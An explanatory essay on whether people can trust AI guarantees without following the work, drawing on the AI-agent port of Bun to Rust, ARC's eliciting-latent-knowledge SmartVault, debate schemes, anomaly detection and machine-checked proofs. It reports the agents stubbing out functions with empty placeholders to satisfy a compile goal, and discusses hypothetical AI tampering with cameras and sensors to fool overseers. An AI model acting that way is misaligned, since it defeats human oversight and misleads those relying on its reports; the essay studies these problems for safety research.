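# Can people verify what an AI guarantees without understanding how it works?

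## What does it mean to accept a guarantee without following the details?

Verification without understanding is the problem of deciding whether to rely on something without being able to follow how it works. People already rely on things this way when they take drugs whose chemistry they cannot explain or cross bridges without reading the engineer's calculations. AI gives the problem a new form, because an AI system can write a program, plan or proof that is too long for anyone to read or too strange for anyone to follow. The output may come with a claim such as "this is safe" or "this has no errors". Researchers in computer science, philosophy and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want) have asked when someone can accept such a claim by checking evidence for it, without checking everything it depends on.

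### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner accepted about a million lines of new computer code after reading only part of it. Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in managing memory kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year, so in practice nobody would have done it. Instead he supervised AI agents, up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at a time, that did it in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in how the project is seen.

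Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust. He read over the resulting guide and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions rather than the code. One instance of Claude wrote each change and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read a good deal of the code himself with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

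The testing was far more thorough than the reading. Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, so the same tests work on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the agents kept working until no tests failed on any of six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the machines were running all the tests, tried some commands by hand, and merged the port into Bun's main codebase on 14 May. By then he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not to release it. He based his decision to merge mostly on the tests, and less on the AI reviews and his own partial reading.

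A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which was itself produced by an AI, counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in the port, sections of code where the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety. The port had passed all its tests with those blocks in place. The team then put it through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran its parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. From 17 June Anthropic shipped the port inside Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. By July Sumner had counted 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Sumner's team announced the first stable release on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026).

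Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thought the tests were a weak basis for the decision. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything in a million lines that nobody had reviewed. Kelley has a stake in the matter, since Sumner was publicly leaving his language, but pointing to the tests can't answer his objection to the claim "this port has no errors".

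Sumner needed a weaker claim, that the port does what the old program did. Tests written around the old program are much better evidence for that claim. A bug that the tests had always missed could carry over from Zig to Rust (at least one did), and the port would still be faithful. The 19 regressions are harder to excuse, because they made the port behave differently from the old program and it still passed every test.

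### Terms

A guarantee is a claim that an AI's output or action has a stated property, offered with evidence that someone can check. The property is what people want to be true of the result, in their own terms. A lorry driver, for example, wants a bridge to hold when she crosses it. A specification is a precise written statement of the property that people can use to judge a proof or a test. For the bridge, it might say that the span must carry a 40-tonne vehicle with a given margin. A bridge can meet every line of its load code and still sway when a crowd walks over it in step, because the people who wrote the code did not consider that case.

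Sumner ran into the same gap. At one stage he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced the functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. The result met his specification but was useless to him.

The prover is the capable but untrusted party that makes the claim, and the verifier is the weaker party that decides whether to accept it. In the Bun case the agents were the prover, and Sumner with his tests was the verifier. Two numbers describe how good a verifier is:

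- Soundness is a bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does. For every false claim and every strategy of the prover, Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ s.
- Completeness is a lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim from an honest prover. For every such claim, Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ c.

A verifier needs both completeness and soundness, so its probability of accepting a true claim, c, must be well above its probability of accepting a false one, s. An inspector could achieve perfect soundness by failing every bridge, or perfect completeness by passing every bridge, without distinguishing safe bridges from unsafe ones.

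Drug trials show why "whatever the prover does" is the most important part of the guarantee. Suppose a regulator's test gives a useless drug at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a fair trial by luck. A manufacturer could run twenty trials of a useless drug and submit only the best result. The chance that at least one trial succeeds by luck can then be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the 5 per cent limit holds only if the manufacturer plays fair. The regulator can prevent this trick by requiring manufacturers to disclose every trial before it starts, though there may be others.

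Nobody can put numbers like these on Bun's tests, which missed the regressions and also failed the port for an improvement. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, but the Rust version needs less working memory for such files and read it successfully. More tests would help, but a test covers only what it runs. According to Rust's documentation for Miri, a bug-finding tool that Bun's team now uses, a clean result covers only one way of using the code in one particular execution.

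### Understanding a thing and having grounds to believe a claim about it

One of the regressions suggests that Sumner could have read all the code and still missed a bug. The Zig code had a check containing a call that added a file to a list, and the Rust version looked almost the same line for line. Zig runs the call every time, but the Rust compiler deletes that kind of check from the version that goes out to users, and the call was deleted with it. The developers' own builds still worked. Someone who read both lines and understood what each was for could easily have approved them.

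A person can understand how something works and still be wrong about whether it works. Someone who knows no Rust can also run the tests and have decent grounds for believing that Bun will start. Understanding often gives people grounds for belief and helps them guess what the tests might miss, but it is one of several sources of such grounds.

Bun is a fairly easy case, however. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code, because the agents translated it so mechanically. People could inspect any single line and compare the new program with the old one, neither of which would be possible in a harder case.

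### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a case. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that protects a diamond from thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good.

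People can follow some of the sequences, but many others are far too complicated, and for those the owner has only the video. The owner doesn't much mind how the vault works and only wants to know whether the diamond is still there. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, produces a video that looks just as good. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone, because the search selects for good-looking videos and some ways of producing them involve tampering.

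Christiano and his co-authors think that installing more cameras, perhaps watching one another, is sensible but unsatisfying. This may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and where it works, it does so only because the system happens not to be capable enough to defeat it. They want a method that holds in the worst case. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. When a camera is added, the search selects sequences that satisfy that camera as well.

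Bun's tests were under some of this pressure too, since the agents worked until the tests passed. But the tests were more trustworthy than the vault's camera because Sumner could read the code, which is how he caught the empty placeholders. The vault's owner cannot read the actions, so ARC proposes getting information about tampering from the predictor. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some form have computed that the tampering happens.

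### Laypeople and experts

Patients ask a doctor, who knows more than they do, and then have to decide whether to believe the answer. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who has none but may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. He holds that B's belief in p can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become.

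B's reasons for believing p are odd, as Hardwig admits, because they concern A and add nothing to the case for p itself. B can check on A by asking another expert, C, but this only makes the chain longer, and the chain still has to end with someone who has the evidence. A programmer who uses Claude Code, for example, relies on Anthropic, which relies on Sumner, who relies on test results and AI reviewers. Nobody in the chain has read the whole program, so the checks themselves have to be evidence for the claim, and their quality matters more than how many people repeat it.

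Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a case Hardwig left aside, the patient whose doctors disagree, and asked how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts to believe. The layperson can try to settle the question itself or judge how reliable each expert is. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and those who followed him chose to judge the experts, since settling the question would require a layperson to outdo trained people in their own subject. To judge the experts, a layperson can consider how many other experts agree with each one, what people who know the field think of each, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

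All of these are weaker when the expert is an AI like the one in the vault. An honest system would produce a long record of videos showing the diamond, but so would a tampering one. Agreement is also hard to weigh. Goldman warned against simply counting the experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this warning is often good advice, but that Goldman's argument for it rests on a principle that is not true in general, roughly that a second opinion adds nothing if it depends on the first. Bun's reviewers are a fair test of that dispute because they were instances of the same model as the writer. Their approval was therefore weaker evidence than that of two strangers, yet they found real bugs the writer had missed, including one where the program would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Separate instructions and a separate view of the code evidently made them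 somewhat independent, though I know of no measurement of how much.

The problem is hardest when the layperson can't rely on any expert's motives. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the layperson's, and suspects that this is the usual situation. Paul Christiano, one of the SmartVault's three creators, goes further in an early Arbital post, *Human arguments and AI control*. He imagines experts who care about neither the user nor the truth. The subject is very complex, and the user has little time but wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared. The user controls only what the experts are rewarded for. AI developers are in the same position, since they control a system's training but may understand little of its reasoning.

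In Christiano's simplest example, one expert makes a recommendation, a second argues against it, and whichever is more persuasive gets a reward. He asks whether any such arrangement can reliably produce the right answer when the experts choose their explanations only for being compelling. He suggested testing this by having a few human experts and a judge who doesn't know their field spend two to eight hours on a hard question, then comparing the judge's answer with the experts' own. Success would be encouraging but would not settle whether the approach works with AI. Human experts may follow the norms of polite discussion even when breaking them would help them win, and they may not be very good at deception. An AI may also think in ways that are much stranger to the judge than another person's, which worries Christiano more than the gap in ability does.

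An advisor game turns the same idea into a test of whether an AI's reasoning is understandable. Two advisors each propose a decision, such as a diagnosis, to a human judge. One wants the judge to do well and the other wants the judge to do badly, and the judge does not know at the start which is which. The AI's reasoning counts as understandable if the friendly advisor and the judge can get good results however the other advisor behaves. By this standard, a vision system is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct. The game has a serious flaw, because the judge can ignore the arguments and do whatever some fixed algorithm recommends. If the algorithm works, the hostile advisor cannot stop the judge from getting good results, but the judge has understood nothing and is trusting an algorithm, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary.

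### Where assurance can come from

If checking an AI's work is easier than doing it, which is open to doubt, someone who cannot follow the details can look for assurance in these places:

- Proof: the prover writes out an argument in such small steps that a simple program can check all of them. People still have to trust that program and the specification.
- Interaction: the verifier asks questions that the prover could not foresee, or sets a second AI to argue the other side, and examines only a small part of the work.
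- Trained honesty: developers train the AI to report what it has worked out, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. It may learn to say what a person watching the video would believe.
- Explanation of internals: researchers derive the claim from the computations inside the model, possibly through an explanation so long that only a machine ever reads it.
- Delegation: people hand the judgement to a person or an AI better placed to make it, and then need Hardwig's kind of reasons for trusting that delegate.

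## Which questions can people ask about events they cannot follow?

Before people can use these methods, they have to decide what to ask. The owner of the SmartVault can ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues call this a narrow question. She can't usefully ask whether some moving part turned the right way at the right moment, because she doesn't know which way is right. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues argue that there is a good chance people could use very powerful AI safely even if they could get true answers only to narrow questions.

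### Narrow questions

A question is narrow if it already means something to the person asking it, and if anyone who knew what had happened would find the answer unambiguous. The diamond question clearly meets both conditions. So would a question about one of the report's other examples, a complicated factory that AIs are building in Tanzania. People might not know what the factory makes, or understand a description of it, but they know what it means to ask whether its products will kill them.

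The definition does not require the AI to teach anyone a new concept, so if the factory depends on physics that nobody has discovered, the AI can leave that physics unexplained. It also does not require the AI to settle borderline definitions. A biologist can know everything about a virus and still be unsure whether to call it alive.

The authors also accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about at all. An AI may attribute such events to chance, meaning only that they are part of what people treat as noise. The authors make this large concession partly because they look for cases where a method of training an honest AI plainly fails. If the AI gave a debatable answer to a vague question, nobody could say whether the method had failed. A case counts against a method only if the AI hid something that matters.

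Getting true answers, even to narrow questions, is a separate problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) address it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### Why does everyone look safe?

Christiano and his co-authors care more about people than about diamonds. Suppose an AI has been running things for a while, and the cameras show people who look safe and seem to be living the lives they want. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs and protected them, they went on living normally, and working cameras recorded it. The authors list other histories that would produce the same pictures, and the table pairs each with a question someone might ask to rule it out.

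| What happened | A question that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The data does not come from the camera | Did this camera record this video? |
| The camera's light sensors have failed | Is the camera working? |
| The camera points at a moving picture of a person | Is anyone in the room? |
| Machines built to look like people are in the room | Are they human? |
| The people in the room are actors, trained to seem happy | Are these the people who lived here before? |
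| They are the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons | Are they deciding for themselves what to do? |

Someone could ask all six questions and still miss a trick that none of them covers. The paper's own list ends with "and so on", and adding questions one at a time has the same weakness as adding cameras to the vault. A better approach, according to the paper, is to use something the tricks have in common, which is the amount of work they take. A person who is really at breakfast looks that way without anybody's help. A screen could show almost anything, so if it shows her at breakfast, someone has worked hard to get the picture right. Similarly, the computers in her brain could make her do all sorts of things, so she behaves normally only because someone operates them that way.

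The most useful question is why the pictures look as they do. For example, people can ask why the woman on camera looks like the woman who was there yesterday. Normally the answer is that she is the same woman and people don't change much in a day. If someone has kidnapped her and replaced her with a double, that answer is false, and an AI that knows about the double must not give it.

The AI can leave out everything else, including how the double was made, which may have taken technology that nobody would understand. The authors would even accept "it just happened by chance". That would be an absurd explanation of a perfect double, but whoever is choosing between plans would still learn that the ordinary story is false. That is enough to reject the plan, which takes much less knowledge than explaining what is wrong with it.

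### Bob, the chair, miasma and the strawberry

The authors test their criterion on some awkward cases. In one, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Neither of them knows that tiny machines in his brain made him say it by nudging the electrical field in a neuron. The authors accept the AI explaining his answer as randomness, because Alice never had a better explanation and doesn't know the ordinary chemistry of Bob's neurons either.

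Then Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer: he knows it and is inclined to be honest. She can't describe how a brain stores and recalls a fact, but her explanation depends on Bob's brain doing it in the usual way. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain, and a machine now works out the answer and stimulates his neurons so that he says it, then it is false that he said "Paris" because he learned it at school. People can therefore ask about a mechanism they can't describe if something they believe depends on it.

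The two cases also show a blind spot. The machines that picked 7 could influence something more important tomorrow, and nobody would be warned. The paper leaves this kind of manipulation to a separate proposal.

An AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no chairs in it. Suppose someone asks it at 7:06 whether this is the chair she was sitting on at 7:05. The AI should still say yes if the chair looks the same because it is the same chair, and no if someone swapped it for a lookalike in between. If someone instead replaced every piece of the chair, one at a time, within that minute, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the explanation "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is plainly false.

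The ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after people have gradually replaced all its planks. The answer hardly matters for the authors' purposes. The ship looks the same because people who repair ships tend to choose similar parts, and this explanation is true and gives no cause for worry. Asking why something looks the same lets people avoid a dispute over the word "same".

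The method works less well when people's theory is wrong. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people overseeing it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the authors would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner made the same ten guests ill, they would like it to say there was no miasma. But they wouldn't fault an AI for getting this wrong, because the theory of miasma isn't detailed enough to give most questions about it a definite answer. Some of what people now believe about minds or health may have the same problem, and people might not discover this by asking an AI questions.

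In the last example, someone tells an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. It is unclear whether the result is really a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. It is easier to say how it came to be like a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything strange and were undoubtedly strawberry plants. The strawberry made from scratch has no such ancestry, and the best explanation people could follow might be that its atoms happened to fall into place.

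Another approach to the strawberry is to teach a system which patterns of atoms qualify. The paper favors tracing the strawberry's history instead, in the hope that the same approach will work for people. A person may have changed in ways that are hard to classify, but someone can ask how she came to be this way, working back step by step to a time when nothing was in doubt.

### Good results that come about in new ways

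Christiano later built a research plan around this idea. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022; ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), he proposed checking whether the diamond appears safe on camera "for the normal reason". If a robber swapped the diamond for a copy that was perfect down to the position of each atom, the copy would still fail this check. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms sit in a stable arrangement that small disturbances don't upset. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because someone carefully put them there.

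A good plan could also fail the test. Suppose that in all the examples the AI learned from, the diamond was safe because nobody tried to steal it. Then a robber comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the test may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. The post describes this as a severe problem.

In the comments, Vaniver, a forum user, argued that important cases are typically like this. When people ask for a cure for a cancer that nobody has cured, there is no normal reason for the cure to work. paulfchristiano replied that the patient does not have to stay healthy for the normal reason, so the AI can use any method to make her well. But she should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that she is healthy.

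To do this, someone has to find where "she is well" or "the diamond is safe" belongs in the history. The post suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is there, whether the robber stayed at home or the AI stopped him. When a robber fakes both readings, they have no shared cause of that kind. So the test could look for the earliest point where the histories of the two readings meet, and accept new events before it. Christiano thought this was plausible, but said he was less sure of it than of the general direction.

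Ramana Kumar, another commenter, doubted that the normal reason would always mean what people want it to mean. The explanation has to describe the computations inside the AI, and the AI may use a concept that matches "diamond" in every example so far but isn't quite what people mean by the word. It could then use its usual computations to predict a safe-looking diamond even when the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that he couldn't see how this would happen, tentatively believed that it couldn't, and wanted a concrete example. Neither of them can easily win the argument while its terms are so loosely defined. According to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, there is no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and finding one may be the biggest part of the problem.

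### Are narrow questions enough?

Questions about familiar things like diamonds and breakfasts are not enough to judge the distant future. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts that people don't have yet.

They answer that people can postpone such questions. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, then later, wiser people can work out what they want, perhaps by passing the judgement along a chain of delegates. Until then, the AI has to get only the basics right. In a future that is going well, anyone who knew the facts could tell that the people in it were alive and healthy. If that becomes hard to tell, something has already gone wrong. It therefore doesn't matter that the AI has no good answer in the unclear cases, because people can avoid futures that contain them.

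This result would be welcome because nobody would have to explain human values to a machine, but it depends on several assumptions that may not be true.

#### Safety and competition

An AI may face rivals while the people it works for are still thinking things over. The authors assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while an AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence for them. They also assume that people can live with AIs that mostly wait for instructions about what is good. Christiano calls these two assumptions "strategy stealing". An AI that works for people can reason about power as well as one that works against them, so it can gain influence in the same ways and hold it until people decide how to use it. If no AI can gain lasting influence, theirs doesn't need to either.

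The appendix calls these assumptions critical but does little to show that they are true. People need food, clean air and somewhere to live, and a rival AI that looks after nobody avoids those costs. Whether this advantage is trivial or decisive probably depends on how fierce the competition is. The authors may be right that it is small, since feeding everyone would take a small share of a very rich economy's output. But even a small handicap could matter in a war.

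Caution also has a drawback. If people turn down every plan that does not come with the ordinary story, they will turn down some good ones, like the clever defence of the diamond, that a less careful competitor would accept. Christiano said in an interview with Daniel Filan that it would be hard to stop delegating to AI because, if nothing else gets things done nearly as efficiently, people who are worried about AI have nobody else to delegate to. A company in that position might well accept an unclear answer to "are people safe?" and carry on. The AI systems it relies on may also tamper with its sensors, especially if that is easier than achieving the real goal, as the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out.

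#### Ambiguity as a warning

It is often unclear whether someone is healthy or happy, even when no AI has affected them. A widow may be grieving and also glad to be with her grandchildren, and a man in the early stages of dementia may be content. If people treated every unclear case as a sign of disaster, they would reject any future with real people in it. Treating unclear cases as a warning works better for "alive" than for "happy". It might also work if people looked for a sudden rise in such cases instead of expecting none.

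New technology will also create unclear cases, some of them welcome. Surgeons already put electrodes into the brains of some people with Parkinson's disease, so a small device influences some of their neurons. Taken literally, the last row of the table nearly describes these patients. Asking about the history gives a more sensible answer. The patient wanted the device, it steadies her hands, and nobody is using it to impersonate her.

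Things can also go wrong without becoming ambiguous. The authors imagine people breathing air slightly different from the air they are adapted to, which does them no obvious harm but very slowly drives them mad. An outside observer would see people who were alive, fed and cheerful, and when they began to behave oddly, the change might be too subtle to notice. So although ambiguity may be a good reason to worry, people can take little reassurance from its absence. The authors propose that the AI keep people, where possible, in the conditions they are adapted to, which it can do without knowing why the different air is bad for them.

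#### Fairness and autonomy

The appendix mostly covers whether people are alive, healthy and happy. People also want to be treated fairly and to run their own lives, and these are harder to turn into narrow questions.

Suppose a city council lets an AI allocate flats. Two residents could know every fact about the process and still disagree about whether it was fair, because one thinks the flats should go to whoever has waited longest and the other to whoever needs them most. "Was this fair?" is not a narrow question. "Did the system move anyone down the list because of where she was born?" is much closer to one, and the answer depends on causal history, which the authors' method is meant to reveal. But "Would she have got the flat if she had been born somewhere else?" is about something that never happened, and the authors are unsure whether an AI that answers narrow questions could also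 answer questions like that.

The idea that ambiguity is a warning also doesn't fit fairness well. People in well-run societies argue about fairness all the time, so an unclear answer doesn't show that something has gone wrong. Nor can fairness easily be left for later as one of the hard questions, with the AI following current moral views until then, because those views conflict and the council has to give the flats to someone this month.

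Questions about autonomy work somewhat better. Christiano told Filan that if people fail to align AI, he expects the world to go wrong gradually, with people understanding less and less of what is going on. He compared them to a rich man who gives orders to his subordinates, finds that nothing ever really happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. A camera might show that man safe, well fed and happy. But he could ask whether anyone carried out his order, and whether a factory closed because he ordered it or for some other reason. Those are narrow questions, and true answers would show him that he had lost control.

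The answers would not show a person whether his wishes were still his own. In the same interview, Christiano said he was scared that AI would change how people talk to each other and think about what they want. If people went down a bad path, they would be happy with where they ended up, and nobody would be outside it to tell them they had made a mistake. Someone could ask the AI why a woman no longer believes what she believed ten years ago. The answer "She talked to people, thought about it and changed her mind" might be true whether the change was good or bad.

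## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

The owner of the SmartVault can ask whether her diamond is still there, but she can't check the answer. Since the 1990s, people have been able to check the answers to some questions about programs. The supplier attaches a proof, and the user runs a simple program to check it. The user still has to know exactly which property the supplier proved and whether it is the one she wanted.

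### Proof-carrying code

An operating system has a core, the kernel, that controls the whole machine. Users sometimes want to add their own code to it, such as a packet filter, a small program that decides which incoming network data to pass on. Code runs fast there, but a mistake or a malicious instruction can damage everything else. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how a kernel could accept such code from strangers without watching every instruction as it runs:

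1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet in front of it.
2. The supplier compiles the filter, proves that it obeys the policy, and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The user's machine goes through the code and derives a logical statement, the verification condition. If this statement is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. A checker on the same machine tests whether the attached proof really proves that statement.
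5. If it does, the filter runs at full speed with no further checks.

Suppose a packet has n bytes, numbered from 0, and the filter reads byte 20 whenever the packet has more than 20 bytes. The verification condition is

n > 20 ⇒ 0 ≤ 20 < n

which is easy to prove. Now suppose that someone tampers with the filter on its way to the user, so that it reads byte 30 instead. The user's machine derives a different condition, n > 20 ⇒ 0 ≤ 30 < n. This is false for a packet of 25 bytes, so the old proof fails and nobody can write a new one. The user doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or who has handled it since, which is why Necula and Lee could do without cryptography and trusted third parties.

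Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* assigns the harder task to the supplier. If the checker has no bugs and its logic is consistent, it is perfectly sound, meaning that the probability s of accepting a false verification condition is 0, however clever or dishonest the prover is. Unlike Bun's tests, a proof covers every possible input. Completeness is weaker, because the kernel will reject a safe filter if its honest supplier cannot find a proof.

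A proof assistant applies the same idea to mathematics. Most AI companies' announcements in 2026 have relied on one called Lean. People or AIs write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's programming language, and a small core program checks every step. Interactive proofs avoid this full check by having the verifier ask a few random questions.

### What is left to trust

The checker could have a bug, but a more common problem is that a file can pass without proving much. In Lean, a writer can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a step unproved, or add their own axioms. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should check for both, which a program can do.

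A person still has to check that the definitions in a machine-checked proof mean what was intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no customer's balance ever drops below zero, and the programmer represents balances as natural numbers, which start at 0. The theorem is then true of any program, because a natural number can't represent a debt. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a program could let a customer with £3 withdraw £5 and record a balance of 0. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't stop the bank from losing £2 each time this happened.

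A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine or the world. The proof about the packet filter assumes that the kernel gives the filter the packet's true length. If the kernel gives the wrong length, the filter may read someone else's data even though the proof is valid. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* covers ways of reasoning about whether the host does what the proof assumes, and of ensuring that a policy is consistent. Consistency matters because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a supplier could use them to prove that any program is safe.

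In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a Lean proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has an official description of what counts as one. Anyone could download the proof and run the checker. Before relying on the proof, an outsider would need to do this on a clean machine, inspect the imports and axioms, and compare the formal statement with Clay's description. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside the company had done all this.

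### A sorting program that loses the list

Even a very familiar task can be hard to specify. A sorting program takes a list, such as 3, 1, 3, and should return 1, 3, 3. A first attempt at a specification might be that the output is in order:

out[1] ≤ out[2] ≤ … ≤ out[m]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes about one line, and any checker would accept it. Sumner's agents similarly replaced functions with empty placeholders to get Bun to compile.

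Someone might then require the output to be as long as the input, but the program could return 0, 0, 0. She might also require it to contain the same values as the input and no others. The program could still return 1, 1, 3, which is in order, has three items, and contains only 1 and 3. What she needs is for the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so that every value v appears equally often in both:

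count(v, out) = count(v, in)

If the output is also in order, only one list of numbers will do, and the program has to return 1, 3, 3.

The specification still doesn't cover everything she might care about. A program could satisfy it and still take a thousand years to run, or email the list to a stranger. If she is sorting customers by surname, the specification doesn't settle which of two Smiths comes first. She may not care about the order of the Smiths, but she would have to think of the email to rule it out. Each gap is obvious once someone describes a program that exploits it, and an AI searching for programs it can prove correct is quite likely to find such programs.

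### Can people read specifications?

One reason to have specifications is that people can read them when they can't read the program. Siu, Leahy and Mann, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, looked for evidence of this and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that change over time. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

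So Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, ran a test with 62 adults. Some were members of the public and others belonged to research groups in formal methods, the field that writes and checks specifications. The participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to avoid red players, reach a flag and carry it home. They then read a specification for blue's movements and decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win. For example, someone might write

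G[0,20](distance from red > 1) ∧ F[0,20](blue at flag)

This specification requires blue to stay more than one square from red for the first 20 steps and to reach the flag at some point. Blue could do both without ever carrying the flag home, so the specification would be invalid.

Each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. For each one, participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lose. The researchers paid them extra for correct answers.

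Participants got 45 per cent of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred it.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted a specification that allowed blue to lose. They usually recognised a valid specification, but they were wrong more often than right about an invalid one. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found a winning plan, without looking for a losing one. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

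The experiment may understate how well people would do at work. All the participants were new to the game, and experts in formal methods don't normally check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues also report an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, in which students on a specification course did better with another notation, recognising 89 per cent of the symbols, though they correctly interpreted only 63 per cent of incomplete operations. But the capture-the-flag specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than a real robot's would have, and the red players never moved.

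Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, or showing examples of what each would allow. Examples would probably have helped with the sorting program, because few people would accept "the output is in order" as a specification after seeing a program satisfy it by returning an empty list.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems have become good at writing proofs for statements that people have already checked. The organisers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation review each new problem before adding it, and a program checks the solutions. By early September 2026 the top system on the leaderboard, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems. These are theorems in mathematics, so the score does not measure how well AI writes verified software or specifications.

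OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, came with a Lean proof of every result. According to Scientific American, experts still objected because two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean could not have caught this, since a proof can be correct without being original.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them while working on about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest have only a written argument.

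The number of attempts matters for the results without Lean proofs, for the same reason it mattered in the drug trials. Suppose the model fails on 3,600 problems but writes a plausible proof for each, and whoever selects the results accepts 2 per cent of them. About 72 wrong results would be published. If Lean has checked a proof, it doesn't matter how many other attempts failed.

Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*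 (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

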